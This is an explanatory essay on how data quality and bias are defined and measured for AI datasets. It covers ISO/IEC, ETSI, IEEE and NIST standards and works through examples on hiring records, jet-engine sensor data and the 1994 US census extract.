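# Data quality standards, bias, and whose judgements define a good dataset

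## What "data quality", "bias" and "standard" mean

Data quality is how well a dataset serves a stated use. The same data can be suitable for one use and unsuitable for another. Data quality matters to anyone who builds or buys an AI system because a machine-learning model learns much of its behaviour from its training data, and flaws in the data tend to become flaws in the model.

Suppose that 600 men and 400 women applied to a firm over ten years, that it hired 120 of the men (20%) and 40 of the women (10%), and that its records of these decisions are all correct. The records would be excellent data for a history of the firm's hiring. But a model trained on them to pick future staff by imitating past decisions may well learn to prefer men, whatever the merits of the applicants.

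The manager could repair the table by counting each hired woman 2.25 times. This raises women's hires to 90 out of 450, or 20%, which closes the gap. But the historian now has a table in which women's hiring rate is twice what it really was. Checking the rows more carefully won't settle which version is better, because the manager and the historian need the table for different purposes.

Engineers face the same problem. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners, more than half of them in the car industry, for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*. Even if sensors record a human driver perfectly, the team training a self-driving system on the recording still has to judge whether that person drove well enough to copy.

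### Fitness for use

This idea is usually called fitness for use. Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, took the phrase from the literature on product quality and defined data quality as "data that are fit for use by data consumers", meaning anyone who uses data. They objected that researchers had until then chosen the aspects of quality by intuition or derived them from theory, without asking users.

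So they asked. A first survey, of 25 people who worked with data in industry and 112 MBA students, produced 179 attributes that good data might have. Wang and Strong cut these to 118 and posted them to 1,500 US-based alumni of an MBA programme, who rated each from 1 (extremely important) to 9 (not important). They got 355 usable replies. Accuracy came top with a mean of 1.77, but 99 of the 118 items averaged 5 or better, so these users plainly wanted a good deal more than accuracy. Factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items with similar patterns of ratings, condensed the answers into 20 dimensions. Thirty more people then sorted the dimensions, printed on index cards, into groups. Wang and Strong ended with 15 dimensions in four categories:

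- intrinsic: accuracy, objectivity, believability, reputation
- contextual: added value, relevancy, timeliness, completeness, appropriate amount of data
- representational: interpretability, ease of understanding, consistent representation, concise representation
- accessibility: accessibility, access security

Wang and Strong had first filed completeness under accuracy, but 12 of the 18 people in the first round of sorting put it with relevance to the task, and only four with accuracy. What counts as missing depends on the task. The representational items are more important than they sound. At one investment firm, managers who believed their databases were perfectly accurate learned that users could not always tell whether a figure was in dollars, pounds or yen, or in thousands or millions.

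The list comes from surveys of mostly American business graduates with decisions to make, which limits how general it is. The surveys did not include the people whom the data described. Wang and Strong concede that they cannot prove from first principles that the list is correct or complete, and some of it is out of date. They dropped five dimensions that scored low on importance and that the sorters could not agree where to put, including traceability, the ability to follow data back to their origin. Thirty years later, one practitioner told Gopinath and colleagues that "any data without lineage is not trustable", lineage being the record of where data came from and what has happened to them since.

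Traceability had by then returned in ISO/IEC 25012, the general data quality model that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2008) published with its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC. Of the model's fifteen quality characteristics, five concern the data themselves: accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility and currentness. Availability, portability and recoverability depend on the computer system that holds the data. The other seven, including precision and traceability, depend on both the data and the system.

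ISO's list omits relevancy and amount of data, which Wang and Strong's users cared about, but its definitions still tie quality to use. All fifteen, as reproduced in *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (Papastergios, Ehrlinger and Gounaris, 2025), contain the words "in a specific context of use". For example, data are current when they are of the right age in that context, and the definition does not specify a number of days or years.

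The rules for conforming are just as flexible. An organisation must show that it has addressed each characteristic, but it may exclude any of them if it gives reasons, or use its own categories and map them to the fifteen. It also decides which of its data to assess. ISO (2008) adds in its summary of the standard that the characteristics will differ in importance and priority between stakeholders.

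ISO (2020), in the vocabulary for its separate ISO 8000 series on data quality, defines quality as the degree to which an object's characteristics fulfil requirements, and a requirement as a "need or expectation". This definition leaves open whose needs count. For Wang and Strong, they were the needs of the data's user. In ISO/IEC 5259, a later series for analytics and machine learning, they are the organisation's, according to the definition quoted in *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026). An applicant whom the firm turned down is neither the user nor the organisation.

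### Three senses of "bias"

"Bias" causes more trouble than "quality", because people use the one word for three different things and often slide between them.

Statistical bias is a systematic gap between what data or an estimate shows and the true value. Bathroom scales that read two kilos heavy have it, and more weighings on the same scales don't help. For an estimate θ̂ of a true value θ, statisticians write

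bias = E[θ̂] − θ

where E[θ̂] is the average that the estimate would take over many repeated samples. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) traces the idea, tentatively, to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who had in mind a drift away from the true result. Nobody need have acted unfairly for the drift to occur.

Group disparity is a difference between groups in how often they appear in the data, or in their recorded outcomes, whatever its cause. The 20% and 10% in the hiring table are an example. Many writers use names for disparities that also judge them to be wrong. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the difference in average income between men and women as a case of "historical bias", which occurs when a relevant variable depends on a sensitive characteristic "but in principle it should not". The income gap can be calculated from the data,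 but judging that it should not exist requires a standard from outside the data. A table also doesn't show what caused its disparities. The same paper notes that an unrepresentative sample can create spurious correlations that look much like the ones history leaves behind.

In the hiring example, each table is biased in only one of the two senses. As a description of the past, the original table has a group disparity of ten percentage points but no statistical bias. The reweighted table has no disparity in hiring rates but has a statistical bias of ten percentage points in the women's rate. A buyer who asks for "unbiased data" could mean either table.

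The remaining sense of "bias" describes the learning method. Suppose the data are two points, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The line y = x and the curve y = x² both pass through them, but at x = 2 the line predicts 2 and the curve predicts 4. Nothing in the data favours either, so a method needs some other basis for choosing, such as a preference for straight lines, or it can only repeat its training data. Computer scientists call such preferences inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell's standard 1980 definition: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples.

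So nobody can build a learning system that is free of bias in all three senses, but not every inductive bias is a good one. If the true relationship is y = x², a method that fits only straight lines will be wrong however much data it gets, as *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) points out. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, add that among all the rules that fit a given set of examples, at least one gets every new case wrong.

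Waters and Honenberger think that the different senses of bias have something in common. Following the philosopher Thomas Kelly, they define bias as a "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard", such as symmetry between data and reality or between the treatment of one group and another. On this view bias is not bad in itself, and data about a lopsided world ought to be lopsided. Anyone who alleges bias should therefore specify which symmetry is missing, whether its absence is desirable, and why. Waters and Honenberger recommend judging bias in a dataset by the function that the data will serve. A model that measures an unequal reality should generally reproduce the inequality, but a model that informs decisions about people may turn the same inequality into unfair treatment. This seems the right way to handle the cases of the historian and the manager, though someone still has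 to make the hard decision about what the function is. Standards and laws have a separate term, "unwanted bias", for differences in treatment that someone has judged unacceptable.

### Four kinds of dataset

What a mistake in a dataset would even be depends on the kind of dataset.

The hiring records are a table with a row for each person or event and a column for each fact about it. Loan files and patient registers have the same form. An auditor can usually check an entry against something outside the table, such as a payslip or a contract.

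A labelled example pairs an item with an answer, such as a photograph with the word "pedestrian". The answer, or label, comes from an annotator, who is a person or a model standing in for one. Developers often treat one set of labels as correct, called the gold standard, and score other labels against it. Labelling errors can be hard to catch with automated rules. An engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that the checking script cannot detect when an annotator puts a lane marking in the wrong place in a car's laser-scan data, and that there are too many markings for people to check each one.

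Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained on web text. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous number of unlabelled documents. Developers select these documents with quality filters, which can be rules or models. A web page as a whole has no true value to compare it with, so developers need some other idea of good text, such as where the text came from. A practitioner in the same interviews called AI-generated text "silver data" at best, a judgement about its origin that has little to do with whether any sentence in it is false.

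Human preference rankings are used later in training the same models. An annotator reads two or more answers to a question and marks the better one, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer annotators prefer. The label is therefore an opinion. An "accurate" ranking might be one that correctly records the annotator's preference, or one in which the annotator preferred the right answer. The second meaning requires a judgement about which answer is right.

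### Standards, harmonised standards and laws

A technical standard is a published specification that many organisations can apply in the same way. Regulation 1025/2012 on standardisation (European Union, 2024) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated or continuous application and "with which compliance is not compulsory".

The most important international bodies for data standards are ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards bodies. Committees of experts write the drafts. According to the foreword to ISO/IEC 25012, a draft becomes an international standard if at least 75% of the national bodies that vote approve it. A law, by contrast, comes from a legislature or another public authority and binds everyone within its scope. A standard can also become binding on a supplier if a customer writes it into a contract.

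European harmonised standards fall between the two. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes how they are made. The Commission sends a request to the European standardisation organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC drafts the standards for the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and experts join the committee through their national bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the text. The Commission then reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal of the European Union.

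That reference changes the standard's legal effect. Under Article 40 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024), a high-risk AI system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them. Public authorities then have to prove that the system falls short. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it must show in another way that its system meets the requirements. Following ISO/IEC 25012 gives a firm no such presumption, because an international standard does not create one by itself.

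The first harmonised standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The Commission announced its publication in the Official Journal on 19 October, as the trade site Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports. EN 18286 touches on data quality, but the Commission has also requested work specifically on the governance and quality of datasets. Whoever drafts that text will decide, in technical language, much of what a legal duty to have good data requires.

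### What people measure and what they choose

Some of those decisions look like matters of fact. An auditor can count the rows in the hiring table that lack a date, or compare the 160 hires with the payroll. But Reis and colleagues write that the characteristics of a dataset are measurable and its quality is not. If they are right, someone judging a dataset has to decide which characteristics count and how much of each is enough, and the historian and the manager would decide differently.

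## How standards turn quality into measurements

ISO and IEC set out a procedure for making these decisions in the ISO/IEC 5259 series. Its core is Part 2, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (ISO/IEC, 2024), which lists characteristics of data and ways to measure them. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines the vocabulary. Part 3 contains requirements for managing data quality, Part 4 describes a process for managing it, and Part 5 covers governance, meaning who directs the work and answers for it. CEN adopted Parts 1 and 2 as European standards in 2025, but adoption alone does not make them harmonised standards.

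### What Part 2 adds

Part 2 keeps all fifteen characteristics in ISO/IEC 25012 except confidentiality, and adds nine: auditability, balance, diversity, effectiveness, identifiability, relevance, representativeness, similarity and timeliness.

Most of the older characteristics apply to single entries or to the computer system that holds them. For example, an auditor can check one applicant's date of birth without looking at anyone else's. Balance, diversity and representativeness are properties of a whole dataset, so a dataset can do badly on all three even if every entry is correct.

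Balance is how evenly the items fall into groups, and diversity is how many different kinds of item there are. Relevance is whether the rows and columns suit the task. Representativeness is how closely the data match the target population, which ISO/IEC defines as the "population of interest" that a project will draw conclusions about. With 600 men and 400 women, the hiring table is somewhat unbalanced, but it represents the firm's applicants exactly by sex.

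Software can compute only some of these measures. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) sorts the measures in ISO/IEC 5259, and in the older standard that supplies measures for ISO/IEC 25012, by what a computer needs to calculate them. The balance measures need only the data, but all six on the list concern images (brightness, for instance) and wouldn't help the hiring manager. The relevance measures also need reference data or an expert's settings. Two of the four diversity measures need only the data, and the other two need an expert's judgement. The representativeness ratio also needs an expert's judgement, and Jung and colleagues class it as impossible to automate.

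### From a use to a score

The procedure begins with what ISO/IEC calls the data usage scope, which is how and where the data will be used in a task and how they fit into an AI system. The hiring manager might write "to train a model that shortlists applicants". An organisation's model of quality also includes "data quality subjects", the entities that the quality of the data affects. This seems broad enough to include an applicant the firm rejected, though the definition doesn't give that person any say in the later steps.

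Next, the organisation picks characteristics. Reis and colleagues started with more than 38, drawn from several overlapping frameworks. They kept only those that belong to the data themselves, because the way data are collected affects these most directly, and ended with relevance, balance, diversity and similarity. This list leaves out accuracy and representativeness, which may suit people who are planning what to collect, but a buyer with another purpose may well want both.

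Each characteristic then needs a measure. Most of the ISO measures are simple ratios:

X = A / B

where B is the number of items to which a requirement applies and A is the number that meet it. For syntactic accuracy, for example, A is the number of items with "syntactically accurate values". But the standard does not explain how to decide whether a value is syntactically accurate. Jung and colleagues say that organisations hardly use the ISO measures because of gaps like this one.

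Jung and colleagues filled the gaps for 20 measures and published the result as software. Seven of the measures need only the data. The other 13 also need settings, which the software can learn from a second dataset that someone has declared clean. To test the software, they took a 1,000-row table of hospital data, corrupted half the entries in selected columns, and compared the scores before and after.

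The results depended heavily on the measure. Syntactic accuracy, which here means that a value appears on a list of accepted values, fell by 0.49 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the errors were typos. It fell by only 0.004 when the errors were valid values moved to the wrong rows, because every value was still on the list. Semantic accuracy is supposed to measure whether a value is true. Jung and colleagues had a language model judge each value in the context of its row, and this score fell by 0.57 on the misplaced values. So a column with half its entries wrong can have a nearly perfect or a terrible accuracy score, depending on which kind of accuracy the organisation chose. One ISO measure even rose as the data got worse. It is higher when more values occur only once, which makes sense for identity numbers, but in a column of hospital types a typo also creates such a value.

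Then the organisation sets a target. ISO/IEC calls targets acceptance criteria and allows them to be numbers or descriptions. A bank in ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) wants 99% of its card transactions to reach its fraud monitors within two minutes. In a sample of five transactions, the delays are 50, 95, 135, 33 and 160 seconds, so three are on time and the bank scores 60%. With a limit of three minutes, it would have scored 100% on the same data.

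An organisation that wants a single score must also weight the results. ETSI's formula for "integrity" is the plain average of completeness, accuracy and consistency. In its worked example, a small customer table scores 0.94, 0.89 and 0.90 on these, for an integrity of 91%. ETSI allows users to change the weights to suit their field. Changing them would make little difference here because the three scores are close, but it can matter a great deal when scores are far apart.

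The last step is to write a data quality report, which under Part 2 contains the requirements, the chosen characteristics and measures, the results, and an assessment of whether the data meet the requirements. A reader who disagrees with one of the choices can then redo the calculation, which they couldn't do if they received only a figure such as "91%".

### ETSI's 18 metrics

ISO mostly leaves open which inputs to use in its calculations, so ETSI's attempt to specify quality measurements down to the numbers is useful. ETSI published it in May 2026 as TR 104 180, a non-binding technical report, and hopes to turn its definitions into a technical specification with standard tests.

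The 18 metrics are completeness, reliability, redundancy, accuracy, timeliness, consistency, integrity, uniqueness, precision, availability, coverage, lineage, anonymity, label quality, traceability, confidentiality, measurement bias and representation bias. Each has a definition, a formula and a small worked example.

Some of the metrics have several formulas, which can give quite different impressions. In one example, an auditor weighs ten products from a warehouse and compares the results with the database. Six match exactly, so accuracy is 60%, but the average error is only 0.14 kg. If the company accepted errors of up to 0.2 kg, accuracy would be 80%.

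Some of the 18 items on the list also measure the same thing. Redundancy is the share of records that are duplicates, and uniqueness is 100% minus that share. Lineage and traceability are both the share of important data elements with a documented history. Anyone who averaged all 18 would therefore be choosing, perhaps without noticing, to count duplicates and documentation twice.

ETSI tried out its metrics on two public datasets.

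### Jet engines

The first dataset comes from NASA and contains simulated readings from 100 aircraft engines as they wear out. It has 20,631 rows, each with 21 sensor measurements and three settings.

Measuring accuracy requires knowing the true values. ETSI used a physical limit instead. Under the engine's operating conditions, one temperature sensor should read between 640 and 645 degrees. ETSI then took the 192 readings from that sensor on one engine, calculated their mean (642.45) and standard deviation (0.5), and counted any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean as a possible error. No readings were that far from the mean, which gave an accuracy of 100%.

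This is a reasonable check for wild readings, but a weak test of accuracy. If the sensor had read one degree too high throughout, the mean would also have been one degree higher. Every reading would still have been within three standard deviations of the mean and between 640 and 645, so the statistically biased data would have scored 100%. The check covered only 192 of the more than 433,000 sensor readings in the dataset, yet ETSI reuses the result in an integrity score for the whole dataset, which also comes to 100%.

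ETSI is also inconsistent about the limit, giving the range in degrees Celsius in one place and in degrees Rankine, an American engineering scale, in another. A temperature of 640 degrees Rankine is only about 82 °C. ETSI marked the dataset down to 75% on traceability because the units of some sensors were unclear.

Still, the auditor can use physics here. An engineer who knows the engine can say what a temperature should be, and another engineer can check it.

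### The 1994 census extract

The second dataset is an extract from the 1994 US census database, which researchers often use to train models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. ETSI assessed the 32,561 training records, each with 14 attributes such as age, occupation and education.

There is no physical limit on a person's occupation. ETSI says that true accuracy is often impossible to calculate for such data, because one would need to compare people's stated incomes with something like tax records, and public datasets rarely allow this. It did not score the extract on accuracy at all. (For label quality, it checked only that 153 people with capital gains above $50,000 had the "more than $50,000" label.)

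Completeness looks easier, since it only requires counting. Three columns have gaps: 1,836 people have no class of employer, 1,843 have no occupation and 583 have no native country, which makes 4,262 missing cells. The table has 32,561 × 14 = 455,854 cells, so

completeness = 1 − 4,262 / 455,854 ≈ 99.1%

Even here someone has to choose what to count. The extract marks missing values with question marks, so a program that looked only for empty cells would report 100% completeness. Completeness falls to 95.6% if the user needs only the three columns with gaps, and to at most 94.3% if the user needs whole records, because 1,843 people have no occupation recorded. Some gaps may not be errors, since a person who has never worked has no occupation to record. ETSI acknowledges that telling such "valid nulls" from lost data takes knowledge that isn't in the table.

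All of these figures describe the people in the extract. Whether the right people are in it is a matter of coverage, which ETSI defines as

coverage = N(present) / N(target) × 100%

where N(target) is the number of entities or categories that ought to appear and N(present) is the number that do. ETSI assumed that the target was the five racial categories of the 1990 census: White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Eskimo, and Other. All five appear, so coverage is 5/5, or 100%.

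One person in each category would have given the same score. And because one category is "Other", anyone who doesn't fit the first four counts as covered. ETSI had said it wanted to know whether the extract covered the entire US population, but when it checked for child workers, it found nobody under 17 in the extract. If it had divided the target into people under 17 and everyone else, coverage would have been 50%.

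I think coverage is still useful, because the formula works well when the target is clear, as in ETSI's example of a retailer with ten sales regions and data from eight of them. But someone has to list what the dataset should include, and the score is only as informative as that list.

ETSI had to make decisions of the same kind for its other scores. Some examples:

| Metric and dataset | ETSI's result | What ETSI had to decide |
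| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability, engines | Core speed varies by 0.051% of its mean | That an engine is healthy for its first 50 cycles, so its speed should hold steady |
| Timeliness, engines | 99.4% | A limit of 100 milliseconds, and how long the network delays are |
| Measurement bias, engines | +2.5 | That the average of all 100 engines is the true value |
| Uniqueness, census | 99.93% | That two identical rows are the same person |
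| Consistency, census | 100% | Which two rules to check |
| Confidentiality, census | 0% | That a public research dataset ought to be encrypted or masked |

The timeliness score is the oddest of these because it doesn't depend on the engine data. They are a fixed file with no arrival times, so ETSI simulated a network whose delays averaged 50 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 20. Those assumptions alone make about 0.6% of readings late, which is the share ETSI found.

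### Who sets the weights

ETSI recommends different priorities for the two kinds of data. For industrial data, it would give high weights to reliability, timeliness and accuracy, to keep operations safe. For data about people, it would give them to representation bias, anonymity and fairness, to prevent discrimination and breaches of privacy. (It counts the gap between men's and women's incomes in the census extract as a representation bias.)

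ETSI doesn't put numbers on these weights or give the census extract an overall score, but the weights would make a large difference. Three of the extract's results are 99.1% for completeness, 100% for coverage and 0% for confidentiality. With equal weights, their average is 66.4%. If confidentiality gets a weight of only 10% and the other two split the rest equally, the average is 89.6%. Even 10% may be too much for a researcher who wants to read the data, but it's surely too little for a person whom a stranger could identify from the table.

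These priorities seem sensible as a first guess, but setting them by field has two problems. First, the historian and the hiring manager both work with data about people but need different things from the same table. Second, accuracy gets a high weight in the field where it is easy to check and no special weight in the field where it is hard. Someone refused a loan because a clerk recorded the wrong income would probably put accuracy first.

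ETSI expects dataset owners to use the metrics to verify their own data and report the results. An organisation with an interest in a good score would then choose the target universe, the threshold, the source of truth and the weights.

### What practitioners do

Whether organisations work in this way at all is a separate matter, and two research groups looked into it in studies from 2026.

Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, surveyed people who build machine-learning products in the EU. Starting in November 2024, they sent the questionnaire to contacts in more than 50 organisations, asked them to pass it on, and advertised it online. Of the 250 people who started, 185 in 24 countries gave usable answers. To encourage honesty, the researchers asked about everyday practice and never explicitly mentioned legal compliance.

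When asked what they do about data quality, 66% of respondents said they fill in missing values, 54% said they align the data with the project's goals, and 50% said they verify accuracy. The 54% figure suggests that many consider fitness for use in practice. But filling gaps with estimates, the most common activity, raises a completeness score whether or not the estimates are right. Guessing all 4,262 missing census cells would bring the extract's completeness to 100%. When asked why they deal with quality problems, 68% cited the performance of their models.

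The most common unsolved problems were missing critical values (43%), poor documentation (41%) and privacy (37%), with data bias at 30%. People who worked on fair representation were more likely to report bias as a problem (a correlation of about 0.58). Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that the work doesn't help, since teams probably take it up where bias is worst.

The survey does not fully establish whether practitioners define quality as the standards do. The researchers based the answer options on an existing list of quality dimensions, so respondents could only choose among definitions they were given. The researchers also recruited through professional networks, and nearly 30% of respondents worked in organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

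Interviews are better for this purpose. A companion study, *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026), reports on hour-long interviews with 14 EU practitioners, held between April and December 2025. Ten worked with data and models, and four had legal and compliance roles. Each described their own work and said how their team would respond to invented cases, such as a model that performs badly for one group.

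These people mostly lacked a target. Several said that attempts to make a model fairer rarely came with clear criteria for success and could make it less accurate overall. One engineer wanted to fix a gap between groups while the business wanted the model live: "It becomes a negotiation rather than a quality decision." It also wasn't always clear who should decide. In one organisation, the data team and the lawyers each thought the other was reviewing the procedures. Reports also tended to come late. One team drew diagrams of where its data had come from only when something had gone wrong.

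Gopinath and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in nine organisations between April and June 2026. They concluded that these practitioners judge data by whether it supports a specific claim about an AI system, rather than against a general checklist. The same data might be good enough to train a model but not to validate it. This criterion is similar to the usage scope in ISO/IEC 5259, but narrower.

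The practitioners departed further from the standards on two points. Some who build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, treated lawfulness as a strict requirement, so text with an unclear licence stays out however good it is. A weighted average can't express such a requirement, because it lets high accuracy make up for failing it. Participants from the car industry, however, put calibration and representativeness ahead of data protection law.

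They also understood representativeness as covering the situations in which a system must behave safely. A product owner who works with crash data explained that a team can study 10,000 crashes and think it understands them while lacking the most important tenth, which includes 95% of the fatal accidents. In the most severe crashes, the impact destroys the recording equipment. Such a table could have a correct value in every cell, and a coverage score would reveal the problem only if someone had thought to put those crashes on the list.

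Both sets of interviews are small, and Wang and Groth's lean towards large companies while Gopinath and colleagues' lean towards carmakers. But in both, practitioners accept the standards' underlying idea that quality depends on use, and the problems begin in the later steps. Teams measure a good deal, but they less often have an agreed threshold or someone responsible for setting one.

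## How acceptable bias is separated from unacceptable bias

Agreeing on a threshold for bias is especially hard because the buyer wants some bias. A bank that lends only to people who are likely to repay deliberately treats everyone else worse. Standards bodies therefore ask organisations to deal only with "unwanted" bias, but it is hard to tell which bias is unwanted.

### IEEE 7003

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 7003-2024, *Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations*, in January 2025. IEEE (2024) wants developers to "define, measure and communicate how bias is used" in a system and to avoid "unwanted differential impact on stakeholders". Bias in this sense seems to cover any systematic difference in how a system treats people, including differences it is designed to make.

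In IEEE's *The Bias Against Bias*, Christopher Clifton, vice chair of the working group behind the standard, describes a shop that offers store cards. The shop expects its system to be biased against people who cannot pay, and most people wouldn't mind, but a bias against men or women would be unwanted. Clifton adds that removing all bias would mean deciding at random. Clare James, another member of the group, mentions a health app for women, which should be biased towards women.

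*IEEE P7003 Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth, 2018), which describes an early draft of the standard, gives the working group's two main tests for bias that should be removed. Bias is unjustified if it rests on criteria for which nobody has given an operational justification, and inappropriate if it is "legally or morally unacceptable within the social context where the system is used". ETSI attributes nearly the same definitions to the published standard, with the useful change that a valid justification must exist. Under the 2018 wording, a firm could apparently pass the first test by offering any reason.

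A bias can pass one test and fail the other. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives the example of car insurance in the EU, where insurers had a sound operational reason to charge women less because men had more accidents. In March 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that this would be illegal from December 2012. The ruling made the bias inappropriate without making the accident figures any less accurate. Conversely, a recruitment tool that ranks applicants by the file names of their CVs has no operational justification, though it may break no law and harm no particular group.

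Bias can also be morally unacceptable without being illegal. An earlier outline of the project, UnBias' *IEEE Standard for Algorithm Bias Considerations (P7003)*, treated bias against groups that no law protects as unacceptable if it harms people's wellbeing and there are "good reasons" to consider it inappropriate. The boundary then depends on what counts as a good reason.

The standard's main tool is the bias profile, a record that an organisation uses to clarify what the system is for, who uses it, whom it affects, and how bias might harm them. The organisation can then decide whether to fix the system or stop using it. IEEE's article recommends repeating the process regularly and whenever the system moves to a new setting, because the users and the population change.

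None of this sets a threshold for acceptable bias. Koene and colleagues expected the standard to list classes of solution instead of prescribing one, because the best solution depends on context. The definition of inappropriate bias is similarly flexible because it refers to social context. This flexibility makes sense, since no single numerical limit would suit insurance, hiring and health apps. But it also means that two insurers could follow the same process, document it equally well, and still reach different decisions about which bias is acceptable.

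### ISO/IEC and NIST

ISO and IEC published a technical report on bias, TR 24027, in 2021. ETSI quotes it as defining bias as "a systematic disparity of treatment, judgment, or outcomes" towards certain groups, which does not imply that the disparity is wrong. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (TS 12791, 2024) builds on that report and covers what to do about unwanted bias.

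TS 12791 defines several kinds of bias. Data bias is defined as properties of the data that, if unaddressed, lead to systems that "perform better or worse for different objects, people or groups". Coverage bias occurs when the population in a dataset differs from the one the model makes predictions about. But the standard has no entry for "unwanted bias", even though the phrase is in its title and its definition of an "at-risk group" depends on it.

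ISO/IEC sets out duties instead of giving a definition. An organisation must consider the people its system makes decisions about and write down requirements for reducing unwanted bias. It must set tolerances for errors before it evaluates the system, and justify them. If the system is right more often for some groups than for others, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference. The stakeholders who took part in the decisions must also indicate whether they are satisfied.

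Setting tolerances in advance is a safeguard because it stops a firm from choosing a limit that its results already meet, but it doesn't determine how strict the limit should be. ISO/IEC also allows a buyer to accept a bias that the supplier has observed and reduced, if it is "deemed appropriate for a given use case", but doesn't specify who decides this. It warns that "quantitative assessment of unwanted bias is not usually tractable" and that such assessment works better with information about where the data came from.

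*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2022, instead sorts biases by source. Systemic bias comes from how institutions and societies work, statistical and computational bias from samples and methods, and human bias from how people think. Knowing the source helps with choosing a remedy, since a better sample can correct a sampling error but won't change how employers promote people. It helps less with deciding which biases are acceptable, and a single gap between groups can easily have all three sources.

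### A ratio of 0.36

ETSI's census extract contains such a gap. Of its 21,790 men, 6,662 (30.6%) earned more than $50,000 a year, and of its 10,771 women, 1,179 (10.9%) did. ETSI divides one rate by the other to get the disparate impact ratio:

ratio = P(high income | woman) / P(high income | man) = 10.9% / 30.6% ≈ 0.36

According to ETSI, people often take a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible bias. The 0.8 threshold comes from a rule of thumb that US regulators use to compare hiring rates. Even in US hiring, a low ratio is not illegal in itself, because an employer can defend it as a business necessity.

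ETSI's practice example fits that origin. A screening tool gives interviews to 80 of 100 applicants from one postcode and 56 of 100 from another, a ratio of 0.70. Because the tool selected those people, it makes sense to ask whether it did so fairly. The 0.36 comes from a census extract, where nobody chose who would have a high income. ETSI nevertheless describes it as "a clear numerical indicator of social fairness issues", which is far more confident than ISO/IEC's warning about numbers.

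The metric also has the wrong name. ETSI calls it "representation bias" and introduces it by asking whether any race or gender is under-represented, but the ratio measures a disparity in outcomes and doesn't depend on how many of the records are women's. Duplicating every woman's record would raise women's share of the table from 33% to almost half and leave the ratio at 0.36. Deleting nine in ten of the women's records at random would reduce their share to under 5% and hardly change the ratio.

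Even as a measure of outcomes, the ratio depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Among the women, 89.1% earned $50,000 or less, compared with 69.4% of the men. Dividing the men's rate by the women's gives 0.78, just under the 0.8 threshold. Kamiran and Calders instead subtract one rate from the other, which gives a gap of 19.6 percentage points whichever outcome is counted. They concede that one can make similar arguments for a ratio.

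### What the gap might mean

The simplest explanation is that the table is right and American women earned much less than men in 1994. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the extract to a supplement to the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 US households a month. They found that $50,000 was at the 89th percentile of women's incomes, so about 11% of women earned more, the same share as in the extract. Because they used the same survey, the match mainly shows that the extract's makers copied the figures accurately.

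Whether the respondents told the truth is a separate issue. Researchers usually call the extract *Adult*, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts its use of trained, paid interviewers as a strength. It also notes that people tend to under-report income in household surveys. If men and women did so to different degrees, the true ratio would not be 0.36, and nobody could detect the error from the table.

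The sample might also be skewed. The extract's makers kept only people who met certain criteria, and each row has a weight that estimates how many Americans it represents, but ETSI counted every row once. The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) dropped the weights when it used the extract to demonstrate fairness methods, because they are not relevant to predicting income. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a claim about the whole population would need the weights.

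A shortage of women distorts the ratio only if the missing women earned differently from those in the table. If another 10,771 women belonged there and 20% of them were high earners, the women's rate would rise to 15.5% and the ratio to 0.51. If 10.9% of them were high earners, the ratio would not change. Survey staff can investigate whether the missing women earned differently, and their findings should not depend on anyone's views on fairness.

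Even if the sample is sound and every figure is true, people can still object to training a model on it. CDEI imagines a credit card company that wants to advertise a premium card to high earners and uses the extract to predict who they are. A model that learns the 1994 pattern would show the card mostly to men, which the company may not want even if the pattern is accurate.

These explanations call for different remedies, so recording them separately is useful. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) proposes a "Data Bias Profile" for this purpose, which would document biases in data unambiguously and link them to ways of reducing them. (It is unrelated to IEEE's record of a similar name.) The census extract could have an entry under each heading in the title: women are a third of the records (underrepresentation), the income label rests on what people told an interviewer (label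 bias), and another column still lists people as "Husband" or "Wife" if a developer deletes the column for sex (proxies).

### Where the cut-off falls

Another weakness of the label is its high threshold. The survey recorded incomes in dollars, but the extract's makers kept only whether each income was above $50,000. The median US income in 1994 was $26,000, and Ding and colleagues put $50,000 at the 76th percentile for everyone and the 88th for Black Americans.

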